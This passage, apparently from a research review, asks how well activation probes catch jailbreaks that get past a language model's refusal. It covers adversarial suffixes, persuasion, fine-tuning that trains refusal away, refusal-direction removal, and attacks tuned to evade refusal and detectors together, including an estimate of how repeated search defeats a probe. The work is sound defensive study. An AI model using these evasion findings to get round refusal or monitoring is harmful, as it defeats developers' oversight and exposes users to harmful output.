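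There is some evidence that a harm signal survives alongside the signal from the jailbreak wrapper. Yin and colleagues' detector performs well on WildJailbreak, a dataset introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) that includes harmless requests rewritten with jailbreak tactics. A detector that responded only to those tactics shouldn't do well on it. But the evaluation set has 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, according to *CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model. The tactics also vary from prompt to prompt, so the harmful and harmless requests don't share the same wrappers.

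*JBShield* (2025) reports two signals in jailbroken prompts. One also appears in plain harmful requests and is associated with words such as "warning". The other appears with jailbreaks and is associated with words such as "sure" and "yes". This fits a model that detects the harm but is pushed to comply anyway. The second signal differs from what Yin and colleagues found in the strengthened heads, whose activity points towards refusal.

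Chowdhury and colleagues come closest to the missing control because their roleplay experiments include harmless requests in military and red-team wrappers. Yin and colleagues score heads at the end of the instruction, which they describe as the point where the model's response is determined. They may therefore be reading close to the markers, where the harmful–harmless difference was weaker in the roleplay experiments.

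### A suffix can't change the tokens before it

Any harm signal at the request's own tokens survives an adversarial suffix intact, because later tokens can't affect earlier activations.

The suffix has to act later in the prompt, at the markers before the reply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested this by preventing the markers from attending to the suffix in any layer, and nearly all the successful jailbreaks then failed. The suffix therefore has to change the activations that a probe at the markers reads, but it can't change the ones that a probe at the request's tokens reads.

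This is harder to use in practice because the developer doesn't know where the request ends and the suffix begins, and the last instruction token belongs to the suffix. The guarantee also fails when the wrapper comes first, as in roleplay and many-shot prompts, because the request's tokens can then attend to it. It doesn't apply to persuasion either, because persuasion replaces the request's tokens.

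### Leftover refusal or a separate harm signal

Yin and colleagues call the signals that survive "robust harmful features", but they measured activity along the refusal direction, not along a separate harmfulness direction like the one Zhao and colleagues found at the last instruction token. The two directions would support different probes.

If the surviving signal is leftover refusal, the model still produces part of its usual refusal signal, but too little to make it refuse. A probe should then read individual attention heads in the middle layers, before their outputs are added together. Suppose two heads each contribute +2 to refusal on a plain harmful request, and an attack changes these contributions to −1 and +3, so the total falls from 4 to 2. A probe that reads the total with a threshold of 3.5 catches the plain request but misses the attack. A probe that reads the second head with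 a threshold of 2.5 catches the attack, provided that harmless prompts in the same wrapper stay below 2.5. This second probe misses the plain request, but the model refuses that request anyway.

Such a probe would still depend on refusal, so its conditional miss rate should be highest for the attacks that suppress refusal most completely. An attacker who only wants an answer can stop as soon as the model complies, so some heads may have stayed active only because the attacks didn't need to suppress them.

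A harm signal separate from refusal could survive even if an attack removed refusal completely. To use it, a developer should train a probe on activations at the request's own tokens or the last instruction token, and include harmful requests the model accepts and harmless ones it refuses. The probe would fail on attacks that change how the model represents the request, as persuasion often seems to do.

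Researchers could test which kind of signal the strengthened heads carry by suppressing them while the model answers Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a prompt could cause harm. If the model started to answer "No" about harmful prompts, the heads would be contributing to its judgement of harm. If the answers stayed the same, the heads would more likely carry leftover refusal or a response to the wrapper. Researchers could distinguish between those two by testing harmless requests in the same wrappers.

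## How often do probes miss the prompts that got past refusal?

The most direct measurement comes from Zhao and colleagues, who built a detector called Latent Guard from their measure of harmfulness belief. They tested it on harmful prompts that the protected model had accepted. Its miss rate on these prompts, where refusal had failed, ranged from 0% to 58.4%, depending on the model and the kind of prompt.

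### Latent Guard's misses

The harmfulness belief measures how much closer a prompt's activations are to the harmful average than to the harmless one. Latent Guard computes these averages from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and flags any prompt that scores above zero.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the text classifier Llama Guard 3 on the same prompts. Each cell in the table gives Latent Guard's miss rate, then Llama Guard 3's, both calculated by subtracting the accuracy they reported from 100%.

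| Harmful prompts the model accepted | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 0% / 0% | 9.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 2.2% |
| Persuasion | 58.4% / 100% | 35.0% / 93.2% | 25.0% / 82.2% |
| Jailbreak templates | 0% / 24.0% | 0% / 50.0% | 46.5% / 8.6% |
| Plain requests, no jailbreak | 6.1% / 54.5% | 40.7% / 62.7% | 45.4% / 40.6% |

How well a detector backs up refusal can depend heavily on the attack. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often each attack succeeded, so suppose that persuasion and templates each get past Llama2's refusal on 20% of attempts. About 11.7% of persuasion attempts would then get past both refusal and the detector, compared with none of the template attempts. The detector misses some persuasion attempts because persuasion can weaken the harmfulness signal itself.

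The requests in the last row are undisguised and come from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark with 44 categories of harmful request, some of which chat models often answer. Latent Guard missed over 40% of them in Llama3 and Qwen2, so refusal and the probe can both fail without a jailbreak. Llama Guard 3 missed 41% to 63% of these requests, which suggests that many are hard to classify or that people would disagree about whether they are harmful.

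Latent Guard missed a smaller share than Llama Guard 3 in eight of the 12 comparisons and tied in one. It did worst relative to Llama Guard 3 on Qwen2's template prompts, where it missed 46.5% and the text classifier missed 8.6%. A developer who ran both detectors would miss at most 8.6% of those prompts. On Qwen2's persuasion prompts, the two together would miss between 7.2% and 25%, depending on how much their misses overlap.

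Two choices probably made this probe look better than a typical one. When computing the harmful average, Zhao and colleagues included harmful requests that the model had accepted, and found that this improved detection. They also included Sorry-Bench requests that the model had refused, so the probe was built partly from prompts in the same style as those in the last row. A probe built only from refused AdvBench requests might miss more.

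The results also leave out the miss rate on harmful prompts that the model refused. Latent Guard often fails when refusal fails, but without that rate we can't tell whether it fails more often than when refusal works. Zhao and colleagues don't give the test set sizes either, so it's hard to judge how much of the difference between, say, 40.7% and 45.4% is due to chance. And because they identified refusals by stock phrases, the model may have refused some "accepted" prompts in other words.

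### What those miss rates cost in false alarms

These miss rates are hard to judge without false-alarm rates, but the main comparison includes only one kind of harmless prompt, XSTest questions that sound alarming, such as how to "strangle options", and that the model had wrongly refused. Latent Guard flagged none of these for Llama2, 21.5% for Llama3 and 8.4% for Qwen2. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15.6%, 50% and 50%, respectively. These rates are useful for reducing unnecessary refusals, but they don't measure how often either system would flag ordinary prompts.

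The closest substitute is in the appendix, where Zhao and colleagues tested the detectors on ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots.

| Detector | Safe examples flagged | Unsafe examples missed |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard on Llama2 | 64.7% | 27.3% |
| Latent Guard on Llama3 | 16.5% | 68.3% |
| Latent Guard on Qwen2 | 19.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.4% | 52.8% |

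Llama2's version of Latent Guard missed no templates and only 6.1% of the plain accepted requests. But here it flagged almost two-thirds of the safe examples, only slightly below its 72.7% rate on unsafe ones. Its low miss rates may therefore come partly from a tendency to score unfamiliar prompts as harmful. That can't be the whole explanation, because it missed most of the persuasive prompts.

Even a false-alarm rate of 16.5% would be far too high for a safeguard that blocks conversations. If 10 of every 10,000 messages were successful jailbreaks, the Llama3 version would flag about 1,650 harmless messages and catch at most 10 jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues say that zero may not be the best threshold, but they report no results at any other, so we don't know what share of the prompts that got past refusal the probe would miss at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

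### A detector that beats refusal on average

Yin and colleagues tested a detector on much more data, about 25,500 prompts from ten public datasets. They counted each refusal by the protected model as a flag and compared how well the detector and the refusals separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Yin and colleagues' detector measures how far each attention head's output at the end of the instruction extends along the refusal direction, in standard deviations from the head's average on harmless prompts. It uses only heads whose scores for plain harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.3. It averages the m highest of these scores and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. They call the method training-free because they fit no weights, but they did choose m and the threshold separately for each model. In Llama-3-8B, m was 875 out of 1,055 candidates, so the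 detector relies on far more than the few heads that attacks strengthen.

They report macro-F1. For the harmful class,

F1 = 2 × harmful prompts caught / (2 × harmful prompts caught + misses + false alarms).

Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for the harmless class, and a perfect detector gets 1. The table lists the model's refusals first and the detector second.

| Protected model | SALAD-Bench | WildJailbreak | HarmBench with attacks | All ten datasets |
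|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.270 / 0.976 | 0.515 / 0.886 | 0.737 / 0.916 | 0.470 / 0.853 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.437 / 0.985 | 0.483 / 0.907 | 0.565 / 0.901 | 0.506 / 0.860 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.887 / 0.964 | 0.888 / 0.943 | 0.864 / 0.891 | 0.797 / 0.888 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.581 / 0.649 | 0.885 / 0.880 | 0.832 / 0.797 | 0.664 / 0.752 |

The detector improved on refusal most for Gemma and Qwen, whose refusals performed badly on these datasets. On Llama-2 it did slightly worse than refusal on two of the three adversarial sets. The last column weights each dataset by size, so SALAD-Bench, with 10,000 prompts, accounts for about 39% of the average.

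The detector still raises many false alarms on harmless requests that safety systems tend to refuse. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of such requests, it flagged 58.2% when applied to Llama-3-8B, fewer than the 67.1% that the model itself refused.

### Why an F1 score can't give the conditional miss rate

Macro-F1 pools misses with false alarms, and it counts a miss the same whether or not the model refused the prompt. Take an invented test with 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, of which the model refuses 60 and answers 40. These three detectors all have a macro-F1 of 0.90:

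| Detector | Misses among the 60 refused | Misses among the 40 answered | False alarms | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 25% |
| C | 0 | 15 | 5 | 37.5% |

On this test, detector A would catch every prompt that got past refusal, while detector C would miss more than a third of them. A developer who saw only the score of 0.90 couldn't tell the two detectors apart.

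When refusal fails on nearly every harmful prompt, though, the detector's overall miss rate is close to its miss rate on the prompts that got past refusal. This makes the SALAD-Bench result for Gemma-2B more informative than the others. On 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, the detector's score of 0.976 means about 240 errors, so it missed at most about 240 harmful prompts. If Gemma refused no more than half of the harmless prompts, its own score of 0.270 implies that it failed to refuse at least three-quarters of the harmful ones, or 3,750. In that case, the detector missed at most about 6% of the harmful prompts that got past refusal.

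I'd put limited weight on that 6%, because the 0.270 itself is odd.

A model that refused nothing would score 0.333 on a balanced set. Either Gemma refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts, or Yin and colleagues didn't compute the scores quite as they describe. They also say that every dataset has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but they list 2,210 prompts for WildJailbreak, the size of the original, unbalanced set. If the harmless half of SALAD-Bench had no jailbreak wrappers, the detector could have scored well partly by recognising wrappers.

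### Probe and refusal at the same false-alarm rate

A detector can also beat refusal on F1 just by balancing misses and false alarms better. Its developer can tune the threshold, while training fixes the rate at which the model refuses harmless prompts. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. They then measured how many harmful prompts the monitor caught, separately for those the model had refused and those it had answered.

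A conditional miss rate requires this split. Mishra and colleagues conclude that, overall, monitors of latent harm work no better than the model's own behaviour at a matched false-alarm rate. One of their tests compared Latent Guard, applied at the final marker, with the probability that the reply would open with a refusal. A developer can get that probability from the model's output without building a probe.

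However, a probe that only equals refusal overall can still be useful behind it. Let a be the share of harmful prompts that the model answers, and let h_ans and h_ref be the shares of answered and refused harmful prompts that the probe catches. The probe's advantage over refusal is

gain = a × h_ans − (1 − a) × (1 − h_ref).

Here a × h_ans is the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches after refusal has failed, and (1 − a) × (1 − h_ref) is the share that refusal stops but the probe misses. When the two are equal, the gain is zero.

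Suppose the model refuses 70 of 100 harmful prompts, and the probe also catches 70. If they are the same 70, the probe misses all 30 prompts the model answered, so the conditional miss rate is 100% and the probe is useless as a backstop. If the probe instead catches 50 of the refused prompts and 20 of the 30 answered ones, the gain is still zero, but the probe misses only 10 of the answered prompts. The conditional miss rate is then 33%, and the two layers together stop 90 of the 100 prompts.

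Adding a probe also increases false alarms. If the model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and the probe flags another 5%, the two together could block up to 10%. A fair test would compare the pair with a model made cautious enough to refuse 10% of harmless prompts by itself. If that model stopped 90 of the 100 harmful prompts, the probe would offer no more protection than stricter refusal.

### Harm probes on unfamiliar prompts

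All of these rates depend on how closely the test prompts resemble the examples used to build the probe. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues found that harm probes classified over 98% of test prompts correctly when those prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. On other datasets, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, and it was close to zero for some combinations of model and dataset.

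An accuracy near zero is worse than guessing. It could arise if a test set contains only harmful prompts and the probe calls nearly all of them harmless, which would put the miss rate close to 100%. The same study's rewritten prompts showed that these probes had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased, so a dataset with different phrasing would contain few of the cues they rely on. This drop in accuracy doesn't depend on refusal failing, so a probe with this weakness would miss many of the prompts that get past refusal even if its errors were unrelated to refusal's.

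Latent Guard's poor results on moderation texts are a similar case. For Qwen2, it missed 49% to 80% of the harmful texts in each of eight categories. When Zhao and colleagues added examples from the category being tested, it missed 5% to 17%. They report no false-alarm rate for this dataset, so the added examples may have led the detector to flag the texts' style as well as the harm.

### Probes that predict whether an attack will work

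Papers on "jailbreak detection" often train probes for different tasks, so their accuracies aren't comparable. The table shows what a perfect probe of each kind should do.

| What the probe predicts | Plain harmful request that the model refuses | Harmless story in a roleplay template | Harmful request in a template that gets past refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Flag | Don't flag | Flag |
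| Jailbreak wrapper | Don't flag | Flag | Flag |
| Attack success | Don't flag | Outside its task | Flag |

All three kinds should flag the prompts in the last column, but they can fail on them for different reasons. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) studied probes that predict whether a jailbreak attempt succeeds. They collected 10,800 attempts, using 35 attack methods on 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A separate model judged whether each reply was harmful, a stricter test than searching for refusal phrases. The probes predicted this judgment from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

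When the training data included every attack method, probe accuracy exceeded 80% on three of the models and was at least 70% on Gemma and Qwen. Kirch and colleagues then tested probes on each of the most successful methods after leaving that method out of the training data. On these held-out methods, linear probes averaged 41% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B, 47% in Gemma-7B, 62% in Llama-3.1-8B and 64% in Llama-3.2-3B. They did much better only in Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training, averaging 79%. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network didn't fix the problem.

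Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. This seems to conflict with Ball and colleagues' finding that undoing the change in activations caused by one type of jailbreak also defeats others. Both could be true if jailbreaks share an effect on refusal but each type also changes the activations in its own way. A probe may learn these type-specific changes because they predict success well on the attacks it was trained on.

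The probes' decision thresholds may also explain part of the failure. The training sets contained equal numbers of successes and failures, but the held-out methods had very different success rates. No attack succeeded more than 14% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B. If the held-out tests used all 300 attempts per method, as their reported sizes suggest, always predicting failure would have been at least 86% accurate on that model. A probe could rank the attempts correctly and still be much less accurate than that if its threshold made it predict too many successes. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would show whether the probes still rank successes above failures on the held-out methods.

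These accuracies don't give a conditional miss rate either, because they combine successful attacks that the probe missed with failed attacks that it flagged. But they show that a developer can't use a probe's accuracy on known attack methods to estimate its accuracy on a new method.

### Probes that recognise the wrapper

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained probes to tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. They stacked the activations for many prompts into a three-dimensional array, with one axis for prompts, one for token positions and one for the entries of each activation. They approximated this array as a sum of 20 simple patterns, which gave each prompt 20 numbers measuring how strongly each pattern is present in it. A small classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

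The classifiers separated the two groups well in all eight models tested, including some that had never had safety training and a version of Llama-3.1-8B with refusal removed. The signal therefore can't depend on refusal, which is what a developer wants from a backstop. But the jailbreak prompts consist mostly of personas, roleplay and instructions to ignore safety rules, and a model can represent that style of writing without representing any harm. Kadali and Papalexakis didn't test adversarial suffixes or other algorithmically optimised attacks, and didn't split their results by whether the model refused.

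They also used the classifiers to intervene in the Llama model without refusal, which comes closer to testing whether probes can stop jailbreaks when refusal fails. For each prompt, they skipped every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts from producing a harmful answer, but it also broke the output for 6 of 100 ordinary prompts. Skipping only the attention steps stopped 61 jailbreaks and disrupted 8 ordinary prompts.

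The 22 remaining jailbreaks can't be read directly as a 22% miss rate among prompts that got past refusal. The classifiers may have missed some of them, while others may have been detected but still worked after the flagged layers were skipped. The 78 successes include replies that were merely incoherent, and Kadali and Papalexakis don't report how many of the 100 prompts would have produced harmful answers without the intervention. The training and test jailbreaks also came from the same collection, so the result doesn't cover unfamiliar attacks. Most of the 22 were persona prompts that repeat their instructions throughout the text. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that attacks can also go undetected when their influence is spread over many layers and no single layer's score reaches the threshold.

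## Do probes still work when refusal is trained away or the probe is also attacked?

The jailbreaks discussed so far changed only the prompt and were designed only to get past refusal. But a customer of a fine-tuning service can train the model to stop refusing, and an attacker who knows about a probe can search for prompts that get past both refusal and the probe. When an attacker changes the weights, a probe can help only if the developer still runs the model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the probe out.

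### Training a model to comply

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then accepted harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but the harmfulness belief at the last instruction token stayed almost unchanged, regardless of the number of examples. Latent Guard should therefore still catch these requests. But Zhao and colleagues report the belief only for harmful requests, so we can't tell whether false alarms rose.

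A result in their appendix suggests that some of the refusal signal survives fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not simply remove refusal and leave harmfulness alone. At the final marker before the reply, they subtracted the average activation of accepted harmless requests from that of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now answered. If the refusal signal had disappeared, adding this difference to harmless requests should have caused little refusal. It still caused high refusal rates, and the effect weakened only slightly with more training examples.

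The harmful requests therefore still produced something like a refusal signal while the model answered them. Fine-tuning may mostly change how the model turns that signal into words. Or the signal may represent harm rather than refusal, since adding a harmfulness direction can also cause refusal. In either case, a probe that reads refusal might still work after this kind of fine-tuning, so continuing to work doesn't show that a probe reads harmfulness.

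Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found more direct signs of leftover refusal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing code, on harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal, but for 22 of those 32 it went on to produce harmful content. A probe that detects only the model's plan to refuse could still flag such requests.

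Tian and colleagues also trained probes on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning each model on 300 harmful examples. The fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests, but probes on their late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97, about as well as before fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuned models rarely refused, this nearly measures how well probes work on prompts that get past refusal, although they measured compliance and probe accuracy on different sets of requests.

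A probe with an AUC of 0.97 can still miss many harmful requests. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, it misses about 16% of harmful requests when it flags 5% of harmless ones, and about 37% when it flags 1%.

Probes also kept a high AUC on a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, according to Sel, He and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan-Speak*.

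### Using an old probe on a changed model

Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each version of each model. Their result shows that harmfulness remains readable after fine-tuning, but not whether a probe trained before fine-tuning still works. A developer may want to keep using such a probe after a customer changes the model. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed their harmful and harmless averages after fine-tuning, so their test may not settle this question either.

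Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on four base models, which have had no chat training, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on other prompts.

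A rotation of this size weakens a linear probe only modestly. If the direction separating the two groups turns by an angle θ, a probe that still uses the old direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, which is 87% at 30°. In the reasoning models, the rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

This is good evidence that probes can keep working after substantial training, but none of these successor models had been trained to comply with harmful requests. A probe can also keep its AUC while an overall shift in scores makes its old threshold useless. Part of what the probes still detected may have been alarming wording rather than harm. They flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and on the prompts from outside XSTest, they beat a text-only classifier by as little as 0.03 AUC. Almost any model that can still process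 text will represent alarming words, however training has changed its recognition of harm.

Training a model to comply can change it much more. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used three methods to make Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with nearly all harmful requests. They then asked the models directly whether harmful requests violated safety policy and whether a safe assistant should refuse them.

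| How the model lost refusal | Its stated judgments of harm | Change in its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers | About as good as before in both models | Generally the smallest |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | Collapsed in both models | Largest |
| Removing the refusal direction from the weights | Worse in Qwen, nearly unchanged in Llama | Depended on the model |

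The second row doesn't necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues and Tian and colleagues, who found that the harm signal survives this kind of fine-tuning. Kabir and Tiganj asked the models for a judgment in words, and a model trained to comply may answer such questions badly even if its activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Their fine-tuning also damaged the models more generally, cutting Llama's score on a test of easy science questions from 73.9 to 42.4.

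Another of their results suggests that some recognition of harm survived fine-tuning. They told the models to reflect on safety before answering and scored the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The fine-tuned Llama's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than the drop from 5.0 to 2.7 in the Llama trained by reinforcement learning, although they conclude that fine-tuned models barely responded to the instruction. The large change in activations is still a reason to retest an old probe after fine-tuning, because it may miss a signal that a new probe could find.

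### Removing the refusal direction from the weights

Removing the refusal direction should disable a linear probe at the layer and token the direction came from, but a probe at another layer or token may still work. Little direct evidence exists about harm probes on models edited this way.

Reblitz-Richardson comes closest to testing this. When he removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, its refusal rate on his test requests fell from 25% to zero, while a probe that separates moral from neutral content stayed at 100% accuracy. The model's moral judgments hardly changed either. But the probe's task was easy, since it also reached 100% at every stage of training he checked, including early pretraining. Such an easy test could miss considerable damage, and detecting moral content isn't the same as detecting harmful requests.

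Heavier editing can damage the model's understanding of harm, or at least its ability to explain it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives examples from Qwen-2.5-14B after aggressive removal of weights involved in refusal. In one, the model was asked why a request about stealing personal information was harmful, and its answer cited unclear wording.

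The effect of an edit also depends on which direction it removes. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), removing a harm direction substantially lowered the refusal rates of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on jailbreak prompts they normally refuse. Such an edit could disable a harm probe along with refusal.

A developer can avoid the problem by running the probe on an unmodified copy of the model. In an informal test on a model with 1 billion parameters, combining the probe with a second check, in which the copy judged suspicious prompts, blocked nearly all plain harmful requests. However, running a second model uses up much of the compute that probes save, and the test doesn't show whether a probe works on the edited model.

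### Attacking refusal and the detector together

Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that optimised attacks with access to a model's internals have defeated both refusal and activation-based detectors. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) studied attackers who can change only the prompt but know how the detector works. They tested JBShield on Llama-3-8B. This detector flags a prompt only when it finds both a harm signal and a jailbreak signal. It caught almost none of the adversarial suffixes optimised to defeat both detection and refusal, and an average of 46% of the attacks succeeded. The harm signal had fallen below its threshold on nearly all of these prompts.

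They then proposed a detector that is harder to evade. It measures how well a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers, giving a profile of 15 numbers. It flags any prompt whose profile is unusually far from those of both harmless prompts and plain harmful prompts. It therefore doesn't flag plain harmful requests, which the model is expected to refuse. The table shows how many jailbreaks each detector caught, with the profile detector's threshold set for about 5% false alarms.

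| Jailbreak on Llama-3-8B | JBShield | Profile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial suffixes | 98% | 88% |
| Suffixes optimised against JBShield | About 0% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |

Derya and Sunar argue that an attacker who targets this detector has conflicting aims, because getting past refusal requires disturbing the model's alignment with the refusal direction, but getting past the detector requires a profile that looks normal at every layer and token. They tested attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector. The strongest succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

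The low success rate is encouraging, but their explanation doesn't fit their measurements. Under their sign convention, harmless prompts aligned positively with the refusal direction at layer 18, and plain harmful prompts aligned negatively. An attack that moves a harmful prompt towards the harmless profile should therefore help it both evade the detector and get past refusal. If these aims conflicted, we would also expect some prompts to evade the detector but fail to get past refusal, and none of the 200 did. The printed formula for the attack also doesn't match its description in words, so it's hard to judge how strong the test was.

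The attacker's main difficulty may be controlling several layers at once. The suffixes optimised against JBShield fell between the harmless and harmful profiles at layer 18 but had moved back towards the harmful profile by layer 32. If so, detectors that check several layers would still have an advantage, even if bypassing refusal doesn't conflict with evading the detector.

It's also unclear how far the 7% figure applies beyond this test. All the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, and the three layers were chosen for that model. The attacks only added suffixes, and Derya and Sunar leave open whether the detector would withstand attackers with the internal access that Bailey and colleagues assumed. The detector also missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, which are fluent text and weren't designed to evade it, so attackers have an easier option.

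Fine-tuning could be a bigger problem for this design. Zhao and colleagues found that a refusal signal largely survives fine-tuning, so a harmful request might still produce the usual harmful profile in a fine-tuned model that goes on to answer it. The detector would then not flag the request, because it treats that profile as a sign that the model will refuse. Derya and Sunar didn't test fine-tuned models.

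### Why separate failures can become joint failures

An attacker who also tries to evade the probe must also change the harm signal. They discard prompts the probe catches and keep looking for one it misses.

This can succeed even if the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose a probe misses 5% of the prompts that get past refusal, the same as its overall miss rate. If an attacker can find n such prompts for one request and see which ones the probe flags, the chance that at least one gets past both is

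1 − 0.95ⁿ,

assuming that the probe's errors on these prompts are independent. With 45 prompts, the chance is 90%. In practice, variations on one request will often fail for the same reason, and a developer can slow the search by hiding the probe's decisions or limiting attempts.

The search could be even easier where refusal and the probe depend on the same harm signal. The conflict that Derya and Sunar describe wouldn't protect an ordinary harm probe, which flags high harm scores but not unusual profiles. A conditional miss rate measured on ordinary jailbreaks therefore probably understates how often an attacker who also targets the probe would succeed.

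## How can a probe be built so that it does not depend on refusal?

A probe can end up relying on refusal because its training examples don't separate refusal from harmfulness. Developers usually take harmful requests from a standard set, nearly all of which the model refuses, and harmless requests from everyday tasks, which it answers. The training data then contains almost no harmful requests that the model answers and no harmless requests that it refuses.

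| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Common in training data, probe should flag | Usually missing, probe should flag |
| Harmless request | Usually missing, probe should not flag | Common in training data, probe should not flag |

### How the missing examples break the tie

Suppose the activations contain two useful features, harm (h) and refusal (r), each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The probe computes a·h + b·r and flags anything above a threshold t. In the usual training data, h and r are either both 1 or both 0. With t = 0.5, a probe with a = 1 and b = 0 classifies this data perfectly, but so does one with a = 0 and b = 1, which ignores harm.

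A harmful request that the model answers has h = 1 and r = 0, so it scores a, and the probe flags it only if a is above t. A harmless request that the model refuses scores b, so b must be below t if the probe is not to flag it. A developer who adds only the answered harmful requests could still get a probe with a = b = 1, which flags every refusal. These false alarms matter less when the probe is a backstop, because the model has already refused those requests.

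A handful of extra examples won't help much if the probe compares group averages, as Latent Guard does. If harm and refusal each add their own vector to the activation, the difference between the two averages is

harm vector + (p₁ − p₀) × refusal vector,

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of harmful and harmless examples that the model refuses. With shares of 95% and 0%, the difference still contains 95% of the refusal vector. It contains none only when the two shares are equal.

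Mishra and colleagues found this problem in practice when they rebuilt Latent Guard for 15 open models. They trained one version on harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it answered, reading the final marker before the reply. This version caught only 0.3 percentage points more harmful prompts than an ordinary refusal direction. The original recipe also adds some harmful requests the model answered, but the models answer so few harmful requests from the standard sets that refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful examples for 14 of the 15 models.

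### Finding harmful requests that the model answers

Developers have to produce most of these examples deliberately. Deleting the template markers before the reply, as Zhao and colleagues did in part of their clustering test, is a poor way to do this. Mishra and colleagues repeated it on 18 models and found that refusals fell mainly because the replies became incoherent. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the model did not comply with most of the additional requests.

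Jailbreaks provide real examples of refusal failing, but a training set that includes them also needs harmless requests in the same wrappers, or the probe may only learn to recognise the wrapper. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on WildJailbreak prompts, which use the same style of wrapper for harmful and harmless requests. They added the percentage of harmful prompts it missed to the percentage of harmless prompts it flagged. Random guessing would give a total of 100%, and Latent Guard scored 78% to 96%, depending on the model.

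Softer wording may be an easier way to get harmful requests that a model answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used language models to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same. In eight tries at each version, Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer form. For 86% of these, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful, so the rewriting had not simply made the requests harmless.

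Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, on these rewrites. The experiment shows what happens when a style of wording appears under only one label, though it doesn't involve a probe. Every version in the table uses a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Examples added in training | Answered harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Average detection on 24 unseen harmful sets |
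|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests from OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 44% |

When only the harmful examples included indirect wording, the classifier learned to treat such wording as a sign of harm. Adding indirect harmless requests removed most of the resulting false alarms, but the classifier also detected fewer harmful requests.

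The last row shows a risk of using OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, to supply the refused harmless examples. Many of its requests sound like persuasion attacks, and the classifier apparently learned that this style is safe. Its detection rate on persuasive prompts it hadn't seen fell from 36% to under 4%. Examples that stop a probe from relying on refusal can make it rely on style instead, unless the harmful and harmless examples include the same styles.

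### Labels, tokens and layers

Developers should label training examples by what the request asks for, regardless of what the model did. To check whether this and other choices make a probe independent of refusal, Mishra and colleagues devised a test that compares two models, A and B, on the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. Let π_A be the probability that A's probe scores a prompt A refused above one A answered, and define π_B in the same way for B. Then

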